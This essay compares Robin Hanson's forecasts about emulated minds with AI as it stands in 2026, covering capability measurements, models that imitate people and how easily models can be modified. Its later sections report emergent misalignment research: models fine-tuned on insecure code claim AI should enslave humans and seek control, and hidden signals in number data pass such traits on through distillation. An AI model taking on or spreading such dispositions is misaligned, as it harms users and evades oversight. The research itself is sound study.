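Hanson has a bet with Barnett about whether em-like automation or other automation will be contributing more once labour force participation in the United States has fallen below 10 percent. In 2024, forecasters gave Hanson a 3 percent chance of winning. Well over half of American adults still have jobs or are looking for one, so the success of language models has not settled the bet. If participation never falls below 10 percent, neither side can win. The forecasters were judging which technology will do most of the work at a time that may be decades away.

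In his other bet, Hanson predicted that OpenAI's GPT line of language models would generate less than $1 billion in customer revenue before 2025. By September 2024 forecasters gave him a 1 percent chance of winning, and the final figure from 360 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will Robin Hanson win a bet* page was 0.1 percent. He lost, and OpenAI's revenue in 2024 alone was several times the limit.

This loss matters more than its size suggests, because Hanson chose the measure himself and has long argued that people should ignore impressive demonstrations and look at what customers pay. The bet showed that he had underestimated demand for language models. But a billion dollars is only about one thirty-thousandth of annual US output, so a product can easily pass that mark without changing the economy much.

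### Where AI stands in late 2026

At the rates in Hanson's survey, a subfield that had covered 5 to 10 percent of the distance to human-level ability by 2012 should have reached 8.5 to 17 percent by 2026. No test uses his scale, but some recent tests compare AI with skilled people directly.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures their "time horizons" on tasks that are mostly in software. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the best public models at up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers, and estimates that time horizons double about every 3.6 months.

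The results of Hanson's method also depend on the scale used to measure distance to human level, as time horizons show. Suppose human level meant tasks of 1,000 hours, about half a working year. Going from 1 hour to 27 hours in twenty months covers 2.6 percent of that distance, and at the same number of hours per month the rest would take about 62 years. But 27 hours is only a little over five doublings short of 1,000, and at 3.6 months per doubling the rest would take about nineteen months. Hanson never told his respondents which kind of scale to use, and when a quantity keeps doubling, people who count in ordinary units will think little progress has been made until shortly before it reaches the target.

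The nineteen-month figure is also uncertain. Very long tasks are scarce and expensive to test, so the estimates are noisy. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR reports a horizon of about 12 hours for one model in early 2026, with a 95 percent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. She had guessed in January that the best horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March she thought that was much too low. The November figure was close to her January guess after all, although METR had changed the tasks in the meantime.

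Models are also weaker where nobody can check an answer automatically. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Training works best when a computer can check the result, but it can take years to learn whether a research direction was the right choice.

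Epoch AI, a research group, tested models on work its own staff do, such as graphic design and planning research projects. In October, the two leading models averaged 65 percent on Epoch's marking scheme (Hong, Burnham and Bye, *We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026). Three weeks later, Hong tested six models (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). The best, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, averaged 82 percent, but no model met Epoch's standard for an employee on any task. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. Two Claude models did match a paid contractor at analysing a data centre.

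The business scholar Ethan Mollick asks instead whether AI is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) answers "almost". His definition leaves out physical work and dealing with people, and therefore most whole jobs. Even allowing for that exclusion and for Epoch's stricter marking, it is hard to argue that AI has covered only 17 percent of the distance in office work, though this may not be true of robotics.

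The rate of progress may be rising again. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR also found that most of the increase probably comes from AI doing AI research. Outsiders cannot check this properly because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. If the finding is right, though, AI is now speeding up AI research, an effect that none of Hanson's respondents could have included in a twenty-year average.

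### Hanson's reply

Hanson has not conceded. He became an AI researcher because of demonstrations like these. In 1983, as a 25-year-old physics student, he read about new AI programs, concluded that machines must be close to out-thinking people, and moved to Silicon Valley. In *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, written when GPT-3 was in the news, he said that such demonstrations had appeared in every decade since 1950 and that he had learned his lesson. He gave 2150 as his median date for human-level AI, was "pretty sure" it would not come within thirty years, and offered to bet on that. He still thought ems were slightly more likely than language models to reach human level first.

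Hanson's later post *AI Is GPT, & GPTs Go Slow*, from about 2025, made the economic case. It used "GPT" in the economists' sense of a general purpose technology, such as steam, electricity or the personal computer. Firms got little out of these until they reorganised their work and bought complementary equipment, which took decades. Hanson also counted four joint booms in share prices and enthusiasm for automation since 1900. The first three ended around 1929, 1973 and 2000, and he expected the fourth to end soon. He accepted that millions of people pay for language models, but said the question was whether AI would noticeably change economic growth or workforce participation.

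Others who don't have Hanson's past forecasts to defend reach similar conclusions. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, also class AI with electricity and the internet. Epoch's researchers agree that benchmark scores have risen faster than AI's economic effects. They explain that many benchmarks include only work that is easy to mark, compare models with older models instead of with people, and become targets for training. Hanson similarly discussed on the podcast Cognitive Revolution why success at chess and routine benchmarks predicts economic performance badly.

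This is a reasonable warning about the economy, but it isn't a defense of the survey, because Hanson asked researchers about their programs' abilities, not about how long firms would take to adopt them. A machine could reach human level in a laboratory while its effect on national output remained too small to see.

Hanson's best answer would be to connect the two. Steam engines required new factories because they replaced only part of what workers did. A full substitute for a worker could take over an existing job, and he expects growth to become extremely fast once human-level AI is as cheap to hire as people. On his theory, then, ordinary growth is evidence that AI still falls short of a full substitute, though we can't tell from it by how much.

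### What evidence would settle it

Growth can be ordinary whether AI is two years or decades away from being a full substitute for human workers, so the remaining gap needs to be measured separately. The most useful measurements would be tests like Epoch's, repeated with each new generation of models and marked by the people who would otherwise do the work. If models meet the employee standard on most of Epoch's tasks by 2028, Hanson's rates were very wrong for office work. If models are still designing useless evaluations for METR in 2036, he was right that the unmeasured part of the gap would take the longest to close, even though he misjudged the rest.

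Hanson's own indicators for the economy were growth, workforce participation and the share of income that goes to AI compared with human workers. Other people have attached dates and thresholds to some of these. The writer Freddie deBoer offered a bet, quoted in *zeshen's shortform*, that on 14 February 2029 American unemployment will be no higher than 18 percent and at least 68 percent of people aged 25 to 54 will be in the labour force. He also loses if any single official occupational category has lost half its jobs. zeshen would take his side on everything except that last condition, since some categories are small enough to halve for ordinary reasons.

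The *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) runs longer, to the end of 2033. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 that real American output per person will grow by at least 15 percent within a single year by then. The economist Benjamin Moll and one partner staked $240,000 that it won't. At those odds, the bet is worth taking for anyone who gives such growth more than a 20 percent chance, so MacAskill's side could sensibly bet on it while thinking it unlikely. A win for Moll would fit Hanson's view of slow adoption, but it would also be possible if AI matched people at most office work in 2030 and firms were still reorganising three years later.

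Someone could also repeat Hanson's survey. Most of his respondents named a specific subfield, and he asked them to judge it by its old definition, so the same people could now say how far it has come since they first answered. Cardie and Kautz could answer for language, and Dollar and Legault for robotics. Their answers would help show whether the experts of 2012 misjudged how far their fields had to go or only how fast they would progress.

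## Are language models like emulated human minds?

An AI can do an office worker's job without having anything like an office worker's mind. An em would have a human mind because it would be copied from a human brain, and Hanson relied on this when he worked out how ems would behave at work, in love and in old age. Language models also reproduce much human behaviour, but they acquire it through training, and they lack some of what an em would inherit.

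### How text prediction produces human-like behaviour

Technicians who made an em would not have to specify any of its behaviour. If they scanned a cautious accountant who feared dogs, the em would also be cautious and fear dogs, because they would have copied whatever in the brain produces these traits.

Engineers who make a language model start from behaviour instead, in the form of text written by millions of people. They split the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and have a network assign a probability to every possible next token. They measure its error with a loss, −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave to the token that came next. Forecasters are scored with the same measure of surprise, but using base 2 instead of the natural logarithm. An algorithm then adjusts all the network's settings slightly in the direction that would have lowered the loss, and repeats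 this over an enormous amount of text.

Suppose that 70 percent of people who write "In the morning I always drink" continue with "tea" and 30 percent with "coffee". A model that gives tea a probability of 0.7 and coffee 0.3 has an average loss of 0.7 × 0.36 + 0.3 × 1.20, or 0.61. A model that gives tea 0.99 and coffee 0.01 averages 1.39, because its loss is 4.61 whenever the writer continues with "coffee". Training therefore pushes the network towards the mixture of habits among everyone who writes, whereas an em of one tea drinker would just say "tea".

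The best prediction also depends on the earlier text. If the writer has already complained about the price of coffee beans, the word "coffee" becomes more likely. To predict well across love letters, bug reports and courtroom transcripts, the network has to respond to signs of who is writing, what they know and what they want. This is how a network with no model of any brain produces human-like behaviour, and why a short prompt can make it write like a nurse or a pirate.

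In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) compare these models with libraries, markets and print. They argue that someone who asks a chatbot for a cover letter is really dealing with thousands of earlier job applicants. This explains well where the models' human-like behaviour comes from. They also conclude that people should not see large models primarily as intelligent agents, which is harder to accept now that AI agents can complete long software tasks.

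Post-training, the later training on instructions and tasks, makes a model less like the average writer. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) compares models with people on Psych-201, a large collection of psychology experiments, and finds that post-training makes models match human behaviour less closely across model families, sizes and training methods. Models trained only to predict text have become more human-like with each generation, but the loss from post-training has grown. The products that compete for office work are therefore less like people than the text predictors they are built from.

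Both routes still share the advantage Hanson saw in porting, which is that they obtain human competence without a theory of it.

### What prediction leaves out

A language model is trained on many people's writing but doesn't have any particular person's memories. *Spontaneous Emergence of Agent Individuality through Social Interactions in LLM-Based Communities* (2024) describes a simulation in which ten agents moved around a 50-by-50 grid and sent messages to their neighbours. All ten used the same language model and began with no personality or memories, so any individuality had to come from where they went and what they heard. Ten ems of our accountant, by contrast, would all begin with the accountant's childhood memories, training and fear of dogs.

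Language models also lack bodily drives. People write a lot about hunger, so a model can describe it well, but it has no body that needs food. Designers who want such drives have to add them. *AI Awareness* (2025) describes Humanoid Agents, a system that tracks basic needs, emotions and the closeness of relationships as extra variables. These variables made the agents' simulated days more human-like.

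Language models do not tire or age with use. An agent may do worse as the record of a long task grows, but its operator can start a fresh copy with a summary. Because the model's connections are frozen, the fresh copy will have learned nothing from the work beyond what the summary contains, whereas ten years in a job change a person.

Learning to predict text also doesn't give a network a single stable self. The same network can write as a grieving widow or a teenage boy, and argue either side of a case. Post-training gives it a default character, which a prompt can often displace. An emulated accountant asked to play a pirate, by contrast, would still be an accountant with its own plans.

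### Models as stand-ins for particular people

Researchers have tried to make a model imitate a particular person by giving it information about that person and asking it to answer as they would. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had an AI interview 1,052 American adults for two hours each. The participants also took surveys and played economic games. The researchers then tested how well models predicted participants' answers that had not been given to the models. The figures below come from the November 2026 version of the study and cover questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes.

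| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Share of people's own consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic facts only | 60.4% | 76% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Interview and surveys | 72.8% | 92% |
| The person's own answers two weeks apart | 79.5% | 100% |

The last column divides each accuracy by 79.5, the participants' own consistency, because a model can't be expected to predict people better than they repeat their own answers. Stanford HAI's *AI Agents Simulate 1052 Individuals' Personalities with Impressive Accuracy* reported 85 percent on this kind of measure for the first version of the study. Demographic facts alone give 76 percent, so much of the score comes from knowing how people of a certain age, sex and background tend to answer, rather than from copying the individual. The interview and surveys together close about two thirds of the gap between the demographic model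 and the person's own consistency.

Language models captured much less of the individual in a larger set of tests. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran 19 new studies for *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, with 164 outcomes such as whether someone would share an article or apply for a job. They built each "digital twin" by giving a language model one person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions. On their scale, an answer one point off on a seven-point question scores 0.83. The twins averaged 0.748, models given only demographic facts averaged 0.746, and models given no information about the person averaged 0.734. Random answers scored 0.629.

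The correlation between twins and their humans averaged only 0.20, against 0.15 for the demographic models. A correlation of 0.20 accounts for about 4 percent of the variation between people. Peng and colleagues point out that the interview study reported much higher correlations partly because it compared one person's answers with the model's across many questions. A model can score well on that measure by predicting the answers that nearly everyone gives. Peng's group took one question at a time and checked whether the people who scored high had twins who scored high. This is the better measure for a comparison with ems because it tests whether the model has captured how people differ from one another.

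The twins are not much better as a substitute for a crowd. Their average answer missed the human average by about a third of a standard deviation, so asking all the twins estimates that average roughly as well as asking ten real people. In an earlier study with the same participants, twins reproduced only about half of the experimental effects found in the humans.

Both research groups also found the simulated people too rational. In Park's study, interviews and surveys improved predictions of personality but not of choices in games played for real money. Even a model trained on other participants' answers, which reached 75.2 percent on the survey, was no less rational in those games. Text about a person seems to convey their opinions better than their behavior when money is at stake.

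### Models fitted to psychology experiments

Other researchers have tried to predict human choices in general. In 2025, Binz, Akata and colleagues presented Centaur in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. Centaur is a version of Meta's Llama model that they trained further on data from 160 psychology experiments, in which 60,092 people made more than ten million choices in tasks such as picking between slot machines or remembering letters. The researchers wrote out each person's session as text and trained the model to predict only the choices.

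Centaur's average loss was 0.44 on people whose choices were not in its training data, compared with 0.58 for the original Llama and 0.56 for the psychologists' models, each built for a particular kind of task. A loss of 0.44 means that Centaur typically gave a probability of 64 percent (e^−0.44) to the choice a person made, compared with 56 percent for Llama and 57 percent for the psychologists' models. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment. It also beat the original Llama on logical reasoning problems, which Centaur's makers had deliberately left out of the training data.

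Predicting a person's next choice is easier than behaving like a person from start to finish. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two slot machines, one that pays out 80 percent of the time and one that pays out 20 percent. After fifty rounds the odds swap. A trivial model that repeats the player's last choice will predict most rounds correctly, because people mostly stay with one machine. But when the model plays by itself, it never adapts to the swap.

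When Namazova and colleagues let Centaur play by itself, it switched machines only weakly, and in some runs not at all, although it had trained on similar tasks. The original Llama predicted people's choices less accurately but adapted more convincingly. Binz's group had also run free-play tests, in which Centaur earned about as much as people in another slot-machine game and explored to a similar degree. Namazova and colleagues used the same game but looked at how choices changed over the rounds. Centaur did not show the human pattern, so it may have reached similar totals by playing differently.

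Critics also doubted that Centaur used the instructions. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, removed the instructions from four tasks or replaced them with an order always to press J. Centaur still predicted the human choices better than the specialised models did, whereas a person given that order would presumably have followed it. The result without instructions is weaker evidence, because a person can work out the rules of a simple game by reading a record of other people playing it.

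A larger test in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026) answers part of this criticism. Oh and Gobet trained fourteen smaller models on Centaur's data. Across 27 experiments, they kept the format and past choices but hid what participants had seen and the feedback they had received. The models lost 75.7 percent of what they had learned and did worse than chance, so they had been using the content of the experiments, not just continuing a pattern of key presses.

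They did not carry this over well to new situations. On 18 experiments outside the training data, only three of the fourteen models predicted people better than a language model not trained on psychology experiments. By contrast, an em would use the same mind in familiar and unfamiliar experiments.

Even if a model predicted human choices perfectly, we wouldn't know how it did so. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, gave general-purpose language models a description of one of Centaur's main tasks and found that they matched human choices about as well as Centaur did. If systems with different training fit the same data about equally well, the fit is weak evidence that any of them works as a brain does. In the emulation roadmap's terms, Centaur is a simulation. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, describes it as a step towards a "unified model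 of behavior sans cognition".

### Scoring the forecasts about em psychology

These studies make it possible to judge how well Hanson's psychological forecasts about ems describe AI agents, though the forecasts remain untested for ems themselves. Hanson expected ems to be workaholics who still needed rest, loved one another, practised religions, cared about status and eventually retired.

| Forecast for ems | What it depends on | AI agents in 2026 | Score |
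|---|---|---|---|
| Work very long hours, with breaks | Employers copy people who like work, but brains still tire | Run for as long as someone pays, without rest | Long hours match, for a different reason |
| Peak at a subjective age of 50 or more | Decades of learning on the job | Same starting ability on every run | No counterpart |
| Retire when too inflexible to compete | Minds stiffen with age | Developers replace old models with better ones | Replacement matches, ageing does not |
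| Fall in love | Human attachment | Write love letters on request | No counterpart |
| Practise a religion | Beliefs and habits of the person scanned | Argue for or against any faith, depending on the prompt | No counterpart |
| Seek status | Human rivalry | Reproduce status talk from human text | Unclear |

The two partial matches deserve no credit under the rule that the cause a forecast gave must be the one at work. AI agents work through the night because they don't need sleep, so no employer had to find a workaholic to copy. A developer that withdraws an old model is replacing equipment, whereas Hanson imagined retired ems enjoying good entertainment indefinitely. He thought poverty would hurt them less than it hurts people now because most of the ems around them would be poor too.

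Status is harder to score because human writing is full of rivalry, which might influence a model's decisions. But the money games come closest to testing human motives in these studies, and the simulated people behaved less like humans in them than in surveys.

Some of the finer detail doesn't apply to AI agents at all. Hanson suggested that ems, who could never catch a cold, might claim temporary mental illness to get out of things they didn't want to do, but AI agents have no social life that would require such excuses.

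### Caplan's objection about robot-like minds

The economist Bryan Caplan, Hanson's colleague, argued in 2016 that these forecasts would fail even for ems. In a review on Econlib, he noted that Hanson expected employers to copy only a tiny, carefully chosen group of people, yet inferred how ems would live from how people in general live. Employers would surely choose the most "robot-like" people, Caplan wrote, meaning humble workaholics with little personal life who served without complaint. They would do so, he argued in *Robin's Turing Test*, because owners of docile workers need not spend anything on frightening them into obedience. He concluded in *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em* that ems would differ only modestly from other AI, and that discussing their love lives and religiosity was "silly".

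In another Econlib post, Caplan estimated that at least 90 percent of the book's details would be wrong if he was right about who gets copied. Hanson challenged him to check five random pages. Caplan did so in *Hanson's Predictions* and lowered his figure to 80 percent. Hanson recounted in *Caplan Audits Age of Em* and found 19 claims that Caplan had clearly judged, of which Caplan rejected 12, or 63 percent. Half of the rejections came from the assumption that ems are robot-like, and without those the error rate would be about 31 percent. Five pages are a small sample, and each man was scoring his own side of the argument.

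Hanson agreed that competition would select the most productive workers, but said the best evidence about how such workers would behave is the most productive people alive today, who are not remotely robot-like. He had read dozens of articles on what makes workers productive and found nothing that favoured robot-like ones, so he asked Caplan for citations. In *Caplan on Age of Em* he accepted that ems might be somewhat more submissive and workaholic than people now. But he noted that men in the United States, France and Germany worked 68 to 75 hours a week between 1820 and 1850, and that we still understand them by analogy with ourselves.

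The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander had gone further than Caplan, and expected employers to drug ems and remove their sexual desire until they thought only about their task. Hanson replied in *Alexander on Age of Em* that human habits have functions. Breaks make people more productive, letting their minds wander helps them find hidden problems and opportunities, and love and sex help them form relationships that are useful at work.

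Hanson has the better argument about ems. If engineers can make only limited tweaks, they have to accept the whole person, and a docile person can still have a personality, friends and a faith. Caplan's point about the cost of control is sensible, but he gave no evidence that this cost outweighs what a more independent worker produces.

AI agents look more like the workers Caplan described. He was right that buyers would want artificial workers that follow instructions and have no personal life. But developers could train models towards this behaviour directly, so the selection of docile humans he described never took place.

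Hanson's defence of mind-wandering may still be partly right. Epoch found weaknesses in models' office work, such as settling for a first attempt, that one would expect from a worker who thinks only about the task. But there are many other possible explanations, and nobody has shown that something like daydreaming would help.

### Is imitation limited to human level?

An em would start with the abilities of the person scanned. It could run faster and in many copies, but each copy of a mediocre mathematician would still be mediocre. People often argue that language models face a similar limit. The loss is lowest when the model matches what people write, mistakes included, so progress should slow as models approach the best human work.

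Oh and Gobet's experiments show imitation levelling off in a narrow sense. On new participants in familiar experiments, a model with 14 billion parameters had an average loss only 0.019 lower than one with 0.6 billion. People's choices are partly random, so a model that has learned the predictable part has little left to gain. This randomness limits how well any system can predict people, but a system can reach that limit while still being less able than they are, or go on to exceed them in other ways.

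A model trained only to imitate human writing is not strictly limited to the ability of an individual person. Predicting text can require more ability than writing it. For example, someone can quickly multiply two large prime numbers and write down the product followed by the primes. To predict those primes from the product, a model would have to factor it, which is far harder. A model also learns from specialists in every field, so it can combine knowledge that no one person has.

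Reinforcement learning trains a model to reach correct answers rather than to predict human writing. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the steps that led to correct ones more likely. Suppose a model finds a valid proof once in 1,000 attempts. In 1,000 independent attempts, it has a 63 percent chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.999^1000), and training on the successes raises the odds for the next round. Without earlier training on human writing, the success rate might have been zero. After that training, the model needs only a reliable check on its answers, even for problems that no person has solved.

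In 2026, language models went far beyond existing human work in mathematics. In October an OpenAI system refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the time needed to solve a basic logic problem, 3-SAT, must grow exponentially with the size of the problem. A computer checked the proof. Anthropic reported that one of its internal models had found the core of a separate refutation with no human input. Many researchers had built results on the hypothesis, so a model that only continued the existing literature would have kept relying on it. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also found with AI, followed in November.

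These results rule out the forecast that AI built on human text must stall near human level. They don't show what text prediction could have achieved by itself, because the systems also had further training and a lot of computing time for search. Mathematics also has an automatic check that much other work lacks. Without one, developers still depend largely on human examples and ratings, so if imitation keeps models near human level anywhere, it is most likely to do so in that kind of work.

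## Did copyable minds prove opaque and hard to modify?

Developers have trained language models to go well beyond the human writing they started from. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expected that engineers would be unable to change ems this much for a long time. He assumed that brains would remain poorly understood, which would limit engineers to a small set of tweaks to the minds they scanned.

Much of the book depends on this assumption. Findings from psychology and economics are about people, so they apply to ems only while ems have human minds. A study of how often office workers need breaks doesn't help predict the behavior of an em whose owner has deleted that need. By assuming that minds hardly change, Hanson could take human nature as given and ask what people would do if someone could copy them.

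Hanson's 1994 essay argued from evolution, which he said had mostly left the brain's old systems alone and added new abilities by wrapping new modules around them. He thought people would use technology in much the same way, keeping their old motives and abilities inside the add-ons. He also mentioned cruder methods, such as giving an upload the equivalent of a psychoactive drug, or even torturing it, then restarting it from a saved copy to try something else. He didn't recommend this, and he suspected that ordinary people vary enough for employers to find the workers they wanted without it.

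### Old code without the source

Programmers write source code, which contains names and comments that help other people follow it. A compiler turns it into object code, the long list of numbers that the machine runs. Writing on a mailing list in *Critical take on The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) asked readers to imagine having only the object code of dozens of old financial programs. The programs do similar jobs and are all "spaghetti", so tangled that a change in one place can break something far away. He argued that working out a general financial system from them would be very hard, and that engineers who wanted to design a generic mind from scans of particular people would have the same problem.

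Rafal Smigrodzki objected to Hanson's comparison of brains to software. He said that brains are modular, since researchers could already bypass several parts of the nervous system and move a limb with a few hundred electrodes and some signal-processing software. He also argued that a brain organises itself from a small number of principles, so engineers who knew them could build a generic mind and let it learn the rest. Hanson replied that one result with electrodes doesn't show that the brain is more modular than ordinary software, and that nobody knows whether the principles are few. He added that plenty of programs learn from data, and that old statistical software would be just as hard to untangle as old financial software.

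Language models suggest that each man was partly right. As Smigrodzki expected, a short training procedure can produce a general mind, and engineers know every line of that procedure. But they still can't read the network it produces.

Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, reviewed the book in 2016 and listed the opacity of ems among the assumptions he found most uncertain. He noted that Hanson allowed for moderate improvements, at most a doubling of IQ, and found Hanson's reasons for expecting little effect on the rest of the analysis "somewhat plausible". He didn't predict that anyone would re-engineer ems quickly, but he raised the possibility that someone might emulate a bonobo and tweak its intelligence until it surpassed people. That would require only a small change to Hanson's assumptions, and the resulting workers would not be human.

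Scott Alexander expected much larger changes. In *Book Review* (2016), he compared the engineers to someone who can't write a web page but can find out how to change its background colour. Psychiatric drugs already alter people's moods and attention, but side effects on the body limit their use. An em has no body, and an engineer could apply a simulated drug to one small region of its brain. Researchers could run randomised trials on thousands of copies of one em and reload any that died. Alexander also worried that employers would control their workers' reward centres directly.

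Hanson answered that competition favours repairing and repurposing the mind's existing modules over discarding them. This may be true, but it is a claim about what employers would want, and Alexander's trials would help employers test it.

Hanson's assumption combines opacity (how hard a mind is to understand by inspecting its parts) with modifiability (how far anyone can usefully change it). A programmer who has only object code struggles to change what the program does because it is hard to find the instructions responsible. But dog breeders turned wolves into sheepdogs and lapdogs without knowing what a gene was. They needed only variation among puppies and a way to tell which ones herded better.

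### How to change a network nobody understands

Engineers can change a language model without knowing what any of its settings does, because the settings are numbers and a small change in one usually makes a small change in the output. The engineers supply examples and a measure of error. Gradient descent, the algorithm that trains the model to predict text, then calculates for every setting at once whether raising it slightly would increase or reduce the error on an example. If raising one setting by 0.001 would increase the error by 0.002, the algorithm lowers that setting a little, and it adjusts billions of others in the same way.

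Object code gives a programmer no such guidance. If someone changes one digit of an instruction, the program will probably crash or run as before, and neither result shows which digit to change next.

Fine-tuning means running this procedure again on a trained model, with a smaller set of new examples. Low-rank adapters reduce the number of settings that need training. Much of a language model consists of matrices, large grids of numbers that each turn one list of numbers into another. Suppose a matrix W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16,777,216 settings. Engineers can freeze W and train two thin matrices, B (4,096 rows by 8 columns) and A (8 rows by 4,096 columns). The model then uses W + BA in place of W. B and A together form the adapter, which has 65,536 settings, 1/256 as many as W. The number 8 is the adapter's rank, and an adapter of rank 1 would have 8,192 settings.

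An adapter is rather like the add-on modules in Hanson's 1994 essay, because it leaves W unchanged. Hanson assumed that a person surrounded by such modules would remain much the same. But an adapter works in the middle of the network, where it can alter everything the later layers do.

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers often use it to make a small, cheap model behave like a large one.

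Researchers can also edit a single fact. As a network processes text, it computes lists of numbers called activations. Suppose a matrix W in the network receives the list k when the text mentions the Eiffel Tower, and returns a list that leads later layers to answer "Paris". To make the model answer "Rome", researchers find a list v that produces that answer. In the simplest version of the method, they replace W with W + (v − Wk)kᵀ, where k has length 1. The new matrix turns k into v exactly, but it also changes the output for any other input x by the same correction, v − Wk, multiplied by the overlap k·x. If the activations for a restaurant near the tower have an overlap of 0.3 with k, the restaurant gets 30 percent of the change, and the model may start to place it in Rome too. More careful methods reduce this spillover by taking other facts into account.

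In steering, researchers add a chosen list of numbers to the model's activations while it runs, without changing its settings. For example, adding the average difference between the activations for cheerful texts and those for gloomy ones tends to make the output more cheerful. This is the closest counterpart to Alexander's drug for one region of the brain.

### How well training data controls a skill

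Further training can change an existing language model a great deal, and if an employer could change an em as much, it would be odd to call it a tweak. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it made by giving the earlier Kimi K3 much more post-training, according to the Kimi blog. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin 2026) reports the results of Moonshot's own tests. K3 solved 33.3 percent of tasks that involved exploiting real software flaws, while K3.1 Pro solved 81 percent. On a test of factual accuracy, the share of false claims fell from 23.4 to 8.3 percent.

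Moonshot had tried to hold the hacking score down by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data. It planned to publish the model's settings, and nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it. A version trained with that material included solved 90.5 percent of the tasks.

The cuts therefore doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 percent. But the released version still gained 47.7 points over K3, compared with 57.2 for the uncut version, so the cuts prevented only about a sixth of the improvement. One likely reason is that hacking draws heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7 percent on a test of coding agents, almost matching Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4 percent. It also started from K3, so it probably kept much of the hacking knowledge already in K3.

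An engineer who understood the network might have removed the hacking skill and left the rest alone. Moonshot had cruder control. It could leave hacking material out of the training data, but it couldn't stop the model from inferring that material from the rest. The model's modifiability also works against Moonshot, because anyone who downloads K3.1 Pro can fine-tune it on the missing material.

### Small lessons with broad effects

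Training a model on a narrow subject sometimes changes its behaviour on unrelated subjects. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned a language model to write code with security flaws. The model then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to programming, and sometimes claimed that AI should enslave humans. The group had first reported this in 2025 and called it "emergent misalignment".

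The purpose of the code mattered more than the code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a control experiment in which researchers presented the same insecure code as material for a security course, and most of the broad misbehaviour disappeared. Apparently the model had learned something about the kind of author who would slip bad code to an unsuspecting user. This makes sense because the model's original training rewarded it for working out who was writing.

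*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reviews later experiments in which even a single adapter of rank 1 could produce the effect. Such an adapter can add only one fixed list of numbers to a layer's output, scaled according to the input. An addition that simple can hardly contain new opinions on slavery, medicine and money, so most of the bad behaviour must already have been in the model, and the training made it more likely to appear. The type of bad behaviour also depends on the training data. Models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while models trained on incorrect advice tend to make harmful recommendations.

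Distillation can pass on a bad disposition through data that looks harmless. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on insecure code and had it write sequences of numbers. They deleted any sequence that contained a number with unpleasant associations, such as 666 or 187 (the section of California's penal code on murder). Another model trained on the remaining sequences could still become misaligned, even though a person checking them by eye would have found only numbers.

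Some of these effects may be less robust than they look. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also produced broad misalignment through narrow fine-tuning, but found it very sensitive to small details of the data. A few well-behaved examples at first seemed to correct the models almost at once, but most of that apparent recovery came from differences in answer length. Once the lengths were evened out, further training could make the models misbehave, recover and misbehave again.

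This is a serious reason not to treat every bad answer as proof of a deep change in the model. But it doesn't support Hanson's claim that copyable minds would be hard to modify. A model whose character depends on the length of its training examples is very easy to change, though it is hard to change only what one intends to.

### What researchers can see inside

Researchers have much better access to a language model than to a brain. No one can record every neuron in a human brain at once, but anyone with a model's weights can record every activation, change any of them and rerun the same computation. Interpretability researchers use this access to try to explain how networks work. They haven't finished, so a shortage of data can't be the only reason models are opaque.

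Researchers have made progress on emergent misalignment. One way to study it is to record a network's activations during well-behaved and badly behaved answers and calculate the average difference between the two. This difference is a direction in the space of activations, and researchers can remove it. For example, if the activations are (3, 4) and the direction lies along the first coordinate, removing it leaves (0, 4).

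*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* finds that bad training data from four unrelated fields drew on one small subspace, which the model had before fine-tuning. The paper also describes several interventions on that subspace.

| Intervention | Broad misalignment |
|---|---|
| Fine-tune on bad data as usual | 27.7% |
| Remove the subspace from the activations during fine-tuning | 0.0% |
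| Remove it from the adjustments to the settings instead | 26.6% |
| Add it to a model that had no fine-tuning | Up to 45.4%, rising with the dose |

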